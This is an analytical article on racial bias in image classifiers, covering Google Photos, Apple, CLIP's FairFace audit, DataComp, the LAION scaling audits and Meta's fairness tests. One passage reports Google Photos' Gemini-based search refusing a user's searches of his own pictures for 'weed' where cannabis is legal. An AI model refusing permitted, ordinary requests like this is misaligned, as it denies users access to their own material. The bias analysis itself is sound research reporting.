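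Experts differed on whether Google and Apple had fixed the underlying error. In a post that Business2Community reproduced, Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies bias in AI, wrote the day after the newspaper's article that the companies had simply removed the animals from their categories and not dealt with "the root cause of the problem". Ordóñez thought it possible that both companies could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it. Google could have settled the question, without restoring the labels, by publishing how often its models still made the error.

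Marconi told The New York Times that Google had worked with experts and made its image collections more varied, and that this had improved its technology. More varied images would be a sensible remedy if the former employees who blamed a shortage of photos of Black people were right. In 2022 Google also released the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a set of ten shades based on the research of Ellis Monk, which anyone can use to build and evaluate products. Developers can use such a scale to count the dark-skinned people in their pictures and calculate error rates for each shade, but Google's announcement did not give an error rate for Photos.

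Collecting more varied pictures can also go badly. In 2019 Google wanted more people with dark skin in the data for a face-recognition feature on Android phones, and the contractors it hired reportedly targeted homeless people and students for the scans. Google executives called this "very disturbing", according to The New York Times. The project was separate from Photos, but it shows that a promise of "better data" concerns how a company treats people as well as how accurate its software is.

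Some evidence suggests that the weakness persisted under labels nobody had blocked. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril followed up a complaint from a Berlin lawyer whose iPhone had put some pictures of Black people under "Animal". A white colleague at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, said that her children had received the same label, so the complaint alone proved little. AlgorithmWatch therefore compared one of the images, which showed characters with dark skin, with a copy altered slightly to lighten their skin. Apple's software labelled both versions "People" but only the darker one "Animal".

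Google's Cloud Vision, which still identified gorillas in 2018, labeled the darker version "Mammal" but not the lighter one. AlgorithmWatch then tested other cartoon characters, and in most cases adding a dark overlay to the skin made Cloud Vision label the character an animal instead of a human.

Comparing two versions of the same picture isolates the effect of skin tone well, because the pose and background stay the same. It's less clear how far the result applies to photographs. A cartoon face has little of the detail that marks a real one as human, and Kayser-Bril did not say how many characters the group had tried. Still, a filter that blocked only "gorilla" and related labels would let "Mammal" and "Animal" through. Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at Google, called the result "unacceptable" and said several teams were investigating. Apple did not reply.

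Google had already responded differently to another AlgorithmWatch finding. In 2020, the group showed that the company's software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer as "gun", but labelled the same hand as "tool" under a light overlay. Google apologised and, according to Kayser-Bril, now shows "gun" only when the software's confidence score is very high. Because raising the threshold doesn't remove the label, the software can still identify actual guns and outsiders can still test it for mistakes.

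### Photo search since 2023

The New York Times' test in May 2023 seems to be the most recent public test of photo search for primates. Both leading apps have changed a good deal since then, so its results may no longer hold.

In September 2024 Google began letting people search Photos in everyday language. It also gave selected users in the United States early access to Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models to answer questions about a person's pictures. Nearly half a billion people were then using search in Photos every month. Ask Photos was slow at simple tasks, and Google later combined it with the older search so that words like "beach" or "dogs" would bring up results at once while Gemini processed harder questions. Since March 2026, users have been able to switch back to classic search.

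Apple has also rebuilt its search. Before the release of iOS 18.1, heise online's *Photos app* reported that the update would improve search in Photos as part of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. The reporters tried an older version in 2023.

The closest thing to recent evidence about monkeys comes from *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026), which reports that some people find Ask Photos bad at simple tasks such as finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A block on monkey searches could cause this failure, but Ask Photos may just be unreliable in general, since another user complained that it could not find photos containing specific text.

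Google still seems to block some search words in Photos, at least for cannabis. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user who got no results for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", although he said cannabis was legal where he lived. Ask Photos refused the searches, and he said classic search failed too, but "hemp" found the pictures. Wired found the same pattern in 2018, when the app would show a monkey to anyone who searched without using the word "monkey".

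Android Authority thought the likely cause was Gemini's safety filters, which may treat a search of someone's own photos like a request to a chatbot. This would not explain why classic search failed. Google's help page explains how to search for a sunset, a pet or a vet's invoice, but does not mention that some words may not work.

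## What did OpenAI find when it tested CLIP?

OpenAI published how often CLIP mistook people for apes, a figure Google never released for its own software. In 2021, OpenAI researchers gave CLIP pictures of faces and a list of labels that included "gorilla" and "criminal", then counted how often it ranked those labels highest. Radford and colleagues reported the results in the paper that introduced CLIP, and Agarwal and colleagues presented them again that August. The researchers also recorded how many faces CLIP labeled correctly, so readers can compare its results between groups, which the screenshots from Flickr and Google Photos did not allow.

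### Ten thousand faces and 21 labels

OpenAI tested a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14 on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a set of face photos balanced by race, gender and age group. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) explain in *FairFace* that most public collections of faces at the time were heavily White. They gathered 108,501 faces, mainly from Flickr photos, and sorted them into seven race groups.

CLIP had 21 labels to choose from:

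- Fourteen labels combined one of FairFace's seven races with a gender, such as "Black man" or "East Asian woman".
- Four were non-human: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan".
- Three concerned crime: "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

The researchers counted only the highest-scoring label for each face. The first fourteen labels always included a suitable one for an adult's face. The other seven were wrong for everyone, because you can't tell from a portrait that someone is a thief.

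### Who received the non-human labels

CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces, or about 490 people, a non-human label. The rates differed greatly by race. The last column in this table is the sum of the two before it.

| FairFace group | Non-human label | Crime-related label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
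| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Black faces received non-human labels almost twice as often as Indian faces, the group with the next-highest rate, and 2.6 times as often as White faces. If each of the seven groups supplied the same number of pictures, about 1,430, then about 206 Black faces received such a label, which would be about two-fifths of all the non-human labels in the test.

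Agarwal and colleagues published confidence intervals for two of these figures: 4.6% to 5.4% for all faces, and 12.6% to 16.4% for Black faces. These intervals allow for chance in which faces were sampled. Every other group's rate was below 8%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the high rate for Black faces. It could easily explain the difference between the Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian rates, which amounts to one or two faces. CLIP gave none of the 1,430 East Asian faces a non-human label, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%.

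The rate also varied with age. CLIP gave a non-human label to 14% of people under 20 across all races, roughly the same rate as for Black people of all ages.

### "Thief" and "criminal"

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black faces most often, which is consistent with it having absorbed racist associations from the web. Its crime-related labels don't fit that explanation as well. CLIP labelled 24.9% of White faces "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person", compared with 16.4% of Black faces, although the stereotype links crime with Black people. The rate for Indian faces was nearly the same as for White faces. Men received these labels more often than women, at 16.5% against 9.8%.

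The two columns affect each other, though, because each face had only one top label. A Black face that CLIP labelled "gorilla" could not also count as "criminal", even if "criminal" ranked a close second. Without the four non-human labels, some of the faces given those labels would have received a race-and-gender label and others a crime-related one. The crime-related rate could then have been anywhere from 16.4% to 30.8% for Black faces and from 24.9% to 30.4% for White faces, so Black faces might even have had the higher rate. *DataComp* (2023), a study of training data for models like CLIP, avoided this problem by testing the crime-related and non-human labels in separate lists.

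CLIP gave Black, White and Indian faces one of the seven wrong labels between 30% and 32% of the time. But nearly half of the wrong labels on Black faces were non-human, compared with less than a fifth of those on White faces. A single rate for "offensive labels" would have hidden almost all of this racial difference.

The high crime-related rate for White faces may have something to do with the absence of plain "person" from the list of labels. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well CLIP matched White faces with "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". The phrase without a race scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of the White faces in three collections. For Black and Asian faces, the phrase that named the race tended to score higher. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a similar result by Wolfe and Caliskan, who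 used FairFace and found that CLIP treated White, male and middle-aged people as the default.

If "White man" is a weak match for a White man's face, then "criminal" doesn't need a very high score to beat it. This could also help explain why men received more crime-related labels than women. It explains the results for Indian faces less well, because Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP tended to mark people of races other than White with a demographic label. Agarwal and colleagues did not run the test with "person" on the list, which would have been an obvious way to check this explanation.

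### Adding "child"

People under 20 also had a high rate of crime-related labels, about 18%. One likely reason is that the labels covered men, women, animals and criminals, and none of them fit a toddler. The researchers added the label "child" and classified the images again. This table gives the share of faces in each age group that received any of the seven wrong labels.

| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
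|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

For children aged 3 to 9, the rate fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. It halved among those aged 10 to 19, presumably because "child" fits a ten-year-old much better than a nineteen-year-old. For people in their thirties, it barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI reported that the rate for everyone up to the age of 20 fell from about 32.3% to 8.7%.

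CLIP was not retrained between the two runs, so the extra word caused the change in results. Most of the errors on young children went away once the list included a word for children. The errors on adults need another explanation, because the list already included "Black man" and CLIP still gave some Black men a wrong label.

Agarwal and colleagues report that about 0% of people over 70 received a crime-related label, yet 10.4% received one of the seven wrong labels. If both figures are right, almost all of those labels were non-human. Adding a label such as "elderly person" might have reduced these errors, as adding "child" did for the youngest group, but the paper reports no such test.

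The researchers published no breakdown by race with "child" added, so we don't know how the 14.4% rate of non-human labels for Black faces changed. Many of the Black faces given those labels may have belonged to children, since non-human labels were nearly three times as common among people under 20 as in the whole sample. If so, adding "child" would have removed much of the gap between Black faces and the others, but if most belonged to adults, the gap would have remained. The age table also combines non-human and crime-related labels, so the overall fall in non-human labels is unknown.

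The first table shows that the missing "child" label can't fully explain the racial gap. The original list had no suitable label for East Asian children either, yet CLIP gave crime-related labels to only 1.3% of East Asian faces of all ages and non-human labels to none. The missing label therefore did little harm to East Asian children, and something in how CLIP scored the faces must have made its effect worse for others.

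### A difference of 0.006

An example with invented numbers shows how one extra label can have so much effect. Suppose CLIP compares a photo of a Black boy with two labels, and the cosine similarity is 0.232 for "Black man" and 0.238 for "gorilla". CLIP multiplies both by 100, which makes the gap 0.6. Softmax turns that gap into a ratio of about 1.82 to 1, so "gorilla" gets 65% and "Black man" 35%. The user then adds the label "child", which has a similarity of 0.250.

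| Label (invented example) | Similarity | Share with two labels | Share with "child" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black man" | 0.232 | 35% | 11% |
| "gorilla" | 0.238 | 65% | 21% |
| "child" | 0.250 | not on the list | 68% |

The gap of 0.006 is tiny. The vector for "Black man" is about 76.6 degrees from the picture's vector, and the vector for "gorilla" is about 76.2 degrees from it, a difference of roughly a third of a degree. Slightly changing the crop of the photo or the wording of the label might reverse the order.

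Adding "child" to the list leaves the photo's similarity to "gorilla" at 0.238, and "gorilla" still gets 1.82 times the share of "Black man". OpenAI's method counts only the top label, so the photo would be an error with the first list but not with the second. But a product that displayed every label with a share above 20% would show "gorilla" with either list, and would also show "child" with the second.

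If the photo instead shows a man of 35, with the same similarities for "Black man" and "gorilla" but only 0.210 for "child", the shares become 34% for "Black man", 62% for "gorilla" and 4% for "child", so CLIP still chooses "gorilla". An extra label changes the result only if it fits the picture better than the wrong label does. That would explain why adding "child" changed the results a lot for children under ten but little for people in their thirties.

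### Limits of the test

The researchers chose labels "with high potential to cause representational harm", so a third of the list consisted of words that nobody should apply to a face. With labels suited to sorting holiday photos, such as "beach" and "wedding", CLIP would label far fewer than 4.9% of people as animals. The differences between groups are more informative than the overall rate, but they also depend on the list. Three of the four non-human labels were apes and the fourth was "animal", so the test had no specific label for White faces that CLIP might have matched with pigs or dogs.

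The CLIP paper gives only combined totals for the four non-human labels, so it is also unknown how often CLIP chose each one. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) cites the CLIP paper for the statement that CLIP misclassified Black faces as "gorilla" or "thief". The totals don't show whether most of the 14.4% were labelled "gorilla" or the vaguer "animal". If most were labelled "animal", the result would be different and perhaps less damning.

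The wording of the labels may matter even more. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) notes that the original description doesn't make clear whether OpenAI used each label alone or inside a phrase. A smaller CLIP model gave only 0.2% of Black faces a non-human label when each of the same labels was preceded by "a photo of a". Al Sahili and colleagues used that phrase with a released CLIP model that has the same ViT-L/14 design as the one OpenAI tested. The share of faces given a non-human label rounded to 0%, but 13% still received a crime-related label.

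The most widely cited result of the test may depend on a few words of phrasing that OpenAI did not publish. Other differences in the set-up could also be responsible, and rerunning the test with each label both alone and in the phrase would help to separate these causes. The confidence intervals can't show which cause is responsible, because they account only for chance in which faces were sampled.

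The race groups in the results, such as "Black", are based on how strangers judged people's faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo had three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, assess each face, and accepted an answer if at least two agreed. If all three differed, they asked three more, and discarded the picture if those didn't agree either. They then trained a model on the answers and manually checked the faces where its answers differed from the workers'. People of mixed ancestry had to fit into one of the seven groups.

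The groups may also differ in more than race. Once Kärkkäinen and Joo had enough White faces from the United States and Europe, they stopped collecting pictures from those places, so the other groups' pictures probably come more often from elsewhere. Differences in cameras, lighting or picture quality between countries could then look like differences between races. Some of the faces were only 50 pixels wide, which leaves little detail.

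CLIP may have seen some of the test photos during training. OpenAI's *Model Card*, a public description of the model and its proper uses, lists a large collection of Flickr photos called YFCC100M as part of the training data. Most of the faces in FairFace come from the same collection. It isn't clear whether any overlap would have raised or lowered the error rates.

OpenAI tested CLIP as a research model, outside any product. A photo app would add thresholds, blocked words and its own label set, any of which could hide these errors or make them worse. The 14.4% rate therefore can't be used as an estimate for Google Photos or any other product.

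### Why OpenAI published the results

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to show that the usual tests of a vision model miss much of what matters when people use it. CLIP had impressive scores on standard benchmarks, which measure how often a model names the right object, but those scores did not show that it would label one Black face in seven as non-human. The researchers wrote that it is inaccurate, "and potentially dangerously so", to call a model better just because it is more accurate. They described their own tests as preliminary and hoped others would develop broader ones.

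The researchers' main conclusion was that the choice of labels, which they called class design, is a source of bias alongside training data and algorithms. A developer who types in labels for CLIP may never have thought about how it will classify a child's face when every human label describes an adult, so the researchers wanted users to learn to design label sets carefully. OpenAI said it used FairFace's race and gender categories to allow comparison with earlier work and did not endorse them. The researchers also questioned whether software should sort people into such categories from their faces at all.

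The advice is sensible but hard to follow without a test like theirs. OpenAI's researchers could see that "child" was missing because FairFace includes each person's approximate age. A developer with unsorted photos would not have those ages, and might not guess that the list also needed a word for old people or for someone in face paint. Even a developer who added "child" would still have had wrong labels on more than one in eight people in their thirties.

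OpenAI was stricter in the model card. It put every deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, outside the model's intended purpose. It advised against even limited uses, such as image search in a controlled setting, unless developers had first tested the model thoroughly with a fixed list of labels. The version of CLIP that the card describes was downloaded about 6.4 million times in a single month in 2026. Some of those downloads were surely for research, but the count doesn't show how many developers did the testing that OpenAI advised.

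## What have later tests of similar models found?

Researchers have repeated OpenAI's test on several later models, with different faces and sometimes different labels. In most tests, the animal labels nearly disappeared. Crime-related labels remained common, and in some models more common, although the papers' summaries don't always match their own figures.

### DataComp's two models

*DataComp* kept CLIP's training method fixed and varied the data. It selected 1.4 billion picture-and-text pairs from a pool of 12.8 billion from the web, and used them to train a model with the same ViT-L/14 design as the one OpenAI had tested. The new model labelled 79.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model.

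They ran the face test on this "filtered" model and on a "mixed" model, which was trained on four outside collections and a less strictly selected set of the web pairs. Each model sorted FairFace photos twice using the fourteen race-and-gender labels, once with the four non-human labels added and once with the three crime-related labels added.

| FairFace group | Non-human, filtered | Non-human, mixed | Crime-related, filtered | Crime-related, mixed |
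|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| Indian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| White | 0.0% | 0.1% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Latino | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 0.0% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 0.1% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

OpenAI's CLIP had given 14.4% of Black faces a non-human label, but neither of these models gave such labels to a measurable share of Black faces. The paper reports a maximum rate of 0.1% for any group, but its table shows 0.2% for White faces in UTKFace, a second set of face photos the researchers used.

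Putting "a photo of a" before each label may have been enough to remove the error from OpenAI's CLIP. If DataComp used a similar phrase, the wording, not the better training data, may explain its result, and its models may be no less prone to the error than OpenAI's.

Face blurring is another possible explanation for the low non-human rates. To protect privacy, the team blurred the faces it detected in its web pictures, so the filtered model saw few clear faces during training. The model could still tell men from women in FairFace 91.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that some faces escaped the blurring, or that the model relied on skin colour or on clues outside the face. The mixed model also learned from unblurred faces in the outside collections, and its non-human rates were just as low, so blurring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, most of the mixed model's pictures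 were blurred too.

The crime-related labels changed much more between the two models. The mixed model applied them to Black faces four times as often as the other model did, and to White faces almost a third less often. The researchers changed the sources, the selection method and the share of blurred faces all at once, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

### More data, more "criminals"?

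Two audits examined whether a larger training set lessens or worsens such errors. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, compared models trained on two LAION collections, which are public sets of picture-and-text pairs taken from the web. One has 400 million pairs and the other about 2 billion. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended the comparison to 14 models. Only three designs, the small ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, were available in versions trained on each collection, so the evidence about scale comes from those three.

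Both audits used the Chicago Face Database (CFD), which has portraits of 597 people who stated their own race and gender. All wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression against a white background, so lighting and clothing can't explain differences between groups the way they might in FairFace. The models had to choose between OpenAI's seven non-human and crime-related labels and an eighth, "human being", which was the only correct answer. Each label followed the words "a photo of a".

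The 2023 audit reported results only for ViT-L/14. This table gives the share of portraits for which each label scored highest.

| Training data | "Human being", everyone | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection, 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

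The LAION model's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark, rose slightly with the larger collection, from 73.9% to 75.4%. Anyone choosing between the two models by that benchmark would have picked the one that labeled three-quarters of the Black men as criminals.

### Three portraits

The 2024 audit's chart of changes by group gives little support to the claim in its abstract that non-human labels became rarer as the training data grew. In ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, the rates for all four non-human labels stayed the same in every group. In ViT-B/32, the rate for "gorilla" fell by 1.1 percentage points for Black men, "orangutan" by 0.96 for Black women and "chimpanzee" by 1.8 for Latina women. Each of these falls amounts to one portrait, because the database has 93, 104 and 56 people in those groups.

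This also explains why the text describes non-human scores as close to zero but reports that models chose non-human labels, because they did so very rarely. The error was already so rare with 400 million pairs that it could not fall much with 2 billion, so these models can't show whether more data fixes it.

The paper also misdescribes the result it was meant to replicate. It gives 14% as the share of Black faces that CLIP assigned any of the seven offensive labels, but that figure covered only the non-human labels.

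### Percentages and percentage points

According to the same abstract, the probability that a large model labels a Black man "criminal" increases by 65% with more data, and by 69% for a Latino man. These increases are in percentage points. The rate for Black men rose from 12.4% to 77.4%, and the number of Latino men labeled "criminal" rose from 1 to 37 of the 52 portraits.

According to the abstract, the rate in the smaller models also fell by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. These are percentage points too, and they come from ViT-B/32 alone. In ViT-B/16, the rate fell by about 31 and 37 points. The "criminal" label therefore became less common for both groups of men in both small designs and more common in the one large design, which is weak evidence for a general rule about model size.

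The two audits give slightly different starting rates for Black men in ViT-L/14, 14.0% and 12.4%. The later paper's figures seem to be averages across two saved copies of the model, because its 8.06% rate for White men equals 7.5 of 93 portraits, and a single copy would give a whole number.

### One accusation replaces another

The 2023 audit reported that the rate of "human being" labels halved with more data. The 2024 audit reported that it rose in the small models, while in the large one it rose in some cases and fell in others. These findings are compatible. The next table shows the changes in ViT-L/14, in percentage points, as the data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs.

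| Group | People | "Human being" | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 93 | +1.1 | +63 | −65 |
| Black women | 104 | −15 | +20 | −4.8 |
| Latino men | 52 | +5.8 | +69 | −75 |
| Latina women | 56 | −41 | +36 | +5.4 |
| White men | 93 | −2.2 | +54 | −52 |
| White women | 90 | −56 | +21 | +34 |
| Asian men | 52 | +50 | +29 | −79 |
| Asian women | 57 | +11 | +7 | −18 |

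The "human being" changes, weighted by group size, average to a fall of about 9 points, which matches the drop from 18.6% to 9.4% in the earlier paper. The two audits agree about the large model, and the later one also covers small models that behaved differently.

The table also shows that nearly all the Black men whom the model newly labelled "criminal" had previously been labelled "suspicious person". OpenAI's test put both labels in one category. By that measure, the rate for Black men would hardly have changed. It would have risen most for White women, by about 55 points, and fallen by about 50 points for Asian men.

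The model trained on the smaller collection had already given most of the Black men a crime-related label, though a reader of the abstract might suppose it had labeled them as human beings. The change from "suspicious person" to "criminal" still matters, because "criminal" asserts guilt.

An apparent improvement can be equally misleading. When ViT-B/32 was trained on the larger collection, "criminal" fell by 69 points for Black women, but "suspicious person" rose by 62 and "human being" by only about 8.

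The scores changed less than the top labels did. In ViT-L/14, the average softmax share for "criminal" on Black men's portraits roughly tripled, from 0.22 to 0.65, while the number of men whose top label was "criminal" rose more than fivefold.

### How far to trust the portraits

As in OpenAI's test, the rates depend heavily on the list of labels. The list included "human being", which is correct but not how most people would caption a portrait, and it had no "man", "woman" or "person" as alternatives to "criminal". Birhane and colleagues write that another choice of labels, phrase or model could reverse the results, and that they expect a synonym for "human being" to change them.

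The portraits may raise the rate for everyone because they resemble police photographs. They show people with blank expressions facing the camera in front of a plain wall, and news sites pair many such pictures with the word "criminal". This alone can't explain why Black men had a higher rate than Asian men in identical conditions. In preliminary checks, the researchers also found that the models' association of faces with crime correlated strongly with facial width and prominent cheekbones. They warn of a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces.

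The two LAION collections differed in more than size. LAION's curators had used CLIP to discard pairs whose text did not fit the picture, and they lowered the minimum similarity score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector on samples of the captions, and it flagged 0.30% of those from the smaller collection and 0.34% of those from the larger. The models may also have differed in batch size and length of training. The audits show that the large model trained on the larger collection gave worse labels to many people, but they do not show that the quantity of data was the reason.

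### Meta's tests and the return of the apes

Meta developed its own version of the test for models that have no text encoder. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, attached a classifier to each model and ran it on about 3,000 faces from Casual Conversations, a set of videos of people who stated their own age and gender. They counted a harmful label if it was among the five highest-scoring labels for a face and scored at least 0.1. Models trained on unlabelled pictures made fewer harmful predictions on these faces than models trained with labels or hashtags.

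Other Meta papers followed this procedure. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reported that its own model, SEER, made the fewest harmful predictions and labeled people as human most often. *DINOv2* (2023) tested SEER and a newer model on 2,955 images, and both had a non-human rate of 0.0% in every gender, skin tone and age group. The set included roughly 1,300 darker-skinned people, so the test could have missed a true rate of up to about 0.2% for that group.

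DINOv2 also produced almost no crime-related labels, except on two pictures with bars in the background that resembled a prison. However, "prison" was the only crime-related label in Goyal and colleagues' list, so the test couldn't show whether DINOv2 would label people "criminal" or "thief", an error that was common in DataComp and the LAION models.

Another Meta team, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), got a very different result in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*. They tested several versions of CLIP and BLIP-2, a newer model that can also write captions, on face crops from an enlarged edition of Casual Conversations, with 5,567 people from seven countries. The models chose from the 1,000 standard ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face". The team counted a prediction as harmful if most of the top five labels came from a list of 18 apes and monkeys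 plus "pig" and "cockroach".

On average, the models gave such predictions for 72.9% of faces with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%. The paper calls the average gap nearly fourfold, although the ratio of the two averages is 3.4. Apes and monkeys were the most common harmful labels in the large CLIP model.

A face could count as harmful even if its two best labels were "face" and "people", so these figures don't mean that CLIP took seven in ten dark-skinned people for apes. Only two labels on the list directly named something human, so at least three of the top five had to be something else, and a close-up of a monkey looks more like a human face than most objects in ImageNet do. The rule also had no minimum score, whereas Goyal and colleagues had ignored labels scoring below 0.1. When Hazirbas and colleagues weighted the predictions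 by the models' scores, BLIP-2's harmful rate fell below that of every CLIP model.

The gap between skin tones is harder to attribute to the list and the rule, because both were the same for every face. That gap ran in the same direction in every model the team tested, but the direction of the gender gap varied. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP made harmful predictions for 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 made them for fewer women than men.

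Some people received these labels consistently, as Alciné's friend had in Google Photos. Of the 5,566 participants in this part of the analysis, 245 received harmful predictions in all of their videos. Face masks sharply reduced the rate of harmful predictions in every model, so the mouth and nose probably contributed to the error.

The study by Hazirbas and colleagues is the best evidence that models of CLIP's generation still labeled people as animals. It found the error even with the standard phrases around each label, which may have kept the rate near zero in other tests. When every face has a suitable label available, the models seldom rank an ape label first, but among the lower-ranked labels, those for apes still match dark-skinned faces much more closely than light-skinned ones.

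### Models of 2025 and 2026

All the models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025) is more recent, but it also tested CLIP, using labels such as "criminal", "thief" and "fraudster" on FairFace and other collections. Similar but newer encoders, such as SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, were trained on different pictures and captions. The rates for CLIP and the LAION models can't be used to estimate the rates for these encoders, especially since two DataComp models with the same design differed so much.

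In the standard image-classification tests of *DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2, the researchers froze the network and trained a separate layer to assign ImageNet labels. If a test like this measured how often people were labeled as animals, the rate would depend on both the network and the added layer, and a developer who trained the layer on other labels could get a different rate.

Chat models that accept pictures pose a further difficulty because they can describe a person in any words. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested four of them on matched images of Black and White people. When the researchers asked about scenes that might or might not involve a crime, they found no statistical difference by race. But when they asked for open-ended text such as a story, all four models associated the Black man's image with crime, and none did so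 for the White woman's.

The contrast between Black and White men was smaller, since three of the four models also used crime-related words for White men. But when the person was in a courtroom, two models sometimes linked Black men with criminality, while none linked White men with it. Testing these models with a fixed list of answers would not have revealed this.

A developer who tests only for animal labels can also miss other harmful labels, as the results for East Asian faces show. In OpenAI's test, these faces had the lowest rates of both non-human and crime-related labels. *DataComp*'s mixed model also almost never gave them a non-human label, but it labeled nearly a third of them as thieves, criminals or suspicious persons. The presence of apes on CLIP's label list can't explain the rise, because removing them would not have changed CLIP's answer for any East Asian face. Differences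 in how the two lists worded their labels might account for some of it.

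## Why do these errors happen, and why to Black people?

None of the companies published an analysis of what went wrong in its own product. The available explanations come from employees, tests of other models and general knowledge of how such software works. They often mix three separate questions: why software would mistake a person for an animal, why it would do so more often with Black people, and why nobody noticed before release. For example, a shortage of Black testers could explain why Google missed the error in Photos, but not why the software made it.

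### People look like animals

Like many people, a gorilla has two forward-facing eyes, a broad nose above a mouth, and a bare face framed by hair. Rosenberg reported that Google's 2013 tagger mostly confused things that look alike. Mistaking a person for an ape is therefore one of the more predictable errors such a tagger could make.

Classifiers also label white people as animals. On June 30, 2015, Zunger tweeted about Google's software that "until recently, it was confusing white faces with dogs and seals", according to Rao (2015), in *ICYMI*. He had said that the dog labels affected people of all races. Zunger was an insider, but his tweets give no counts or examples. Flickr also tagged a white woman in face paint as an "ape", which supports his general point.

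Meta's researchers measured something similar in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*. They took several networks pretrained on different images, trained them all to assign the same labels, and ran them on faces from Casual Conversations. The non-human labels included apes, monkeys, "dog", "rat", "swine", "slug" and "snake". This table gives the share of faces that received at least one non-human label.

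| How the network first learned | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures with labels | 2.3% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet pictures without labels | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| A billion Instagram pictures without labels, smaller network | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, larger network | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

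Lighter-skinned women had by far the highest rate of animal labels in the network that learned from labelled ImageNet pictures. The paper doesn't break the labels down by animal, so we can't tell how many of these women were labelled "dog" and how many "monkey". Still, the result shows that Black people aren't always the group a classifier most often labels as animals, even when it makes this error fairly often.

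ImageNet's classes may be part of the reason. More than a hundred of the 1,000 standard classes are dog breeds, and very few are kinds of person. A network trained on those labels has to learn small differences between dogs' muzzles and coats, but it can classify nearly every image correctly without learning much about human faces.

Unusual pictures make the confusion more likely. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports a test of Gemma-3, a Google model that answers in sentences, on a portrait of an elderly man. The model described him correctly when the portrait was upright. When it was turned by 90 degrees, the model called him "a very old proboscis monkey" and mentioned fur that was not there. When it was upside down, the model called him a gorilla. This is a single portrait, but only its orientation changed.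 Networks are trained on few sideways faces, and an old monkey was apparently the model's closest match for his wrinkles.

### All wrong answers cost the same

Resemblance explains why the error is possible. The usual training method explains why nothing makes it rarer than harmless errors. After each training picture, the software calculates a cost, and it then adjusts the network to make that cost smaller. The standard formula, cross-entropy, is

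$$\text{cost} = -\ln(p_{\text{correct}})$$

where *p* is the share the network gave to the correct label and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a photo of a woman gets 60% for "person", 39% for "statue" and 1% for "gorilla". The cost is 0.51. If the 39% and the 1% change places, so that the network very nearly calls her a gorilla, the cost is still 0.51. The adjustment that follows lowers each wrong label in proportion to its share, whatever the word means.

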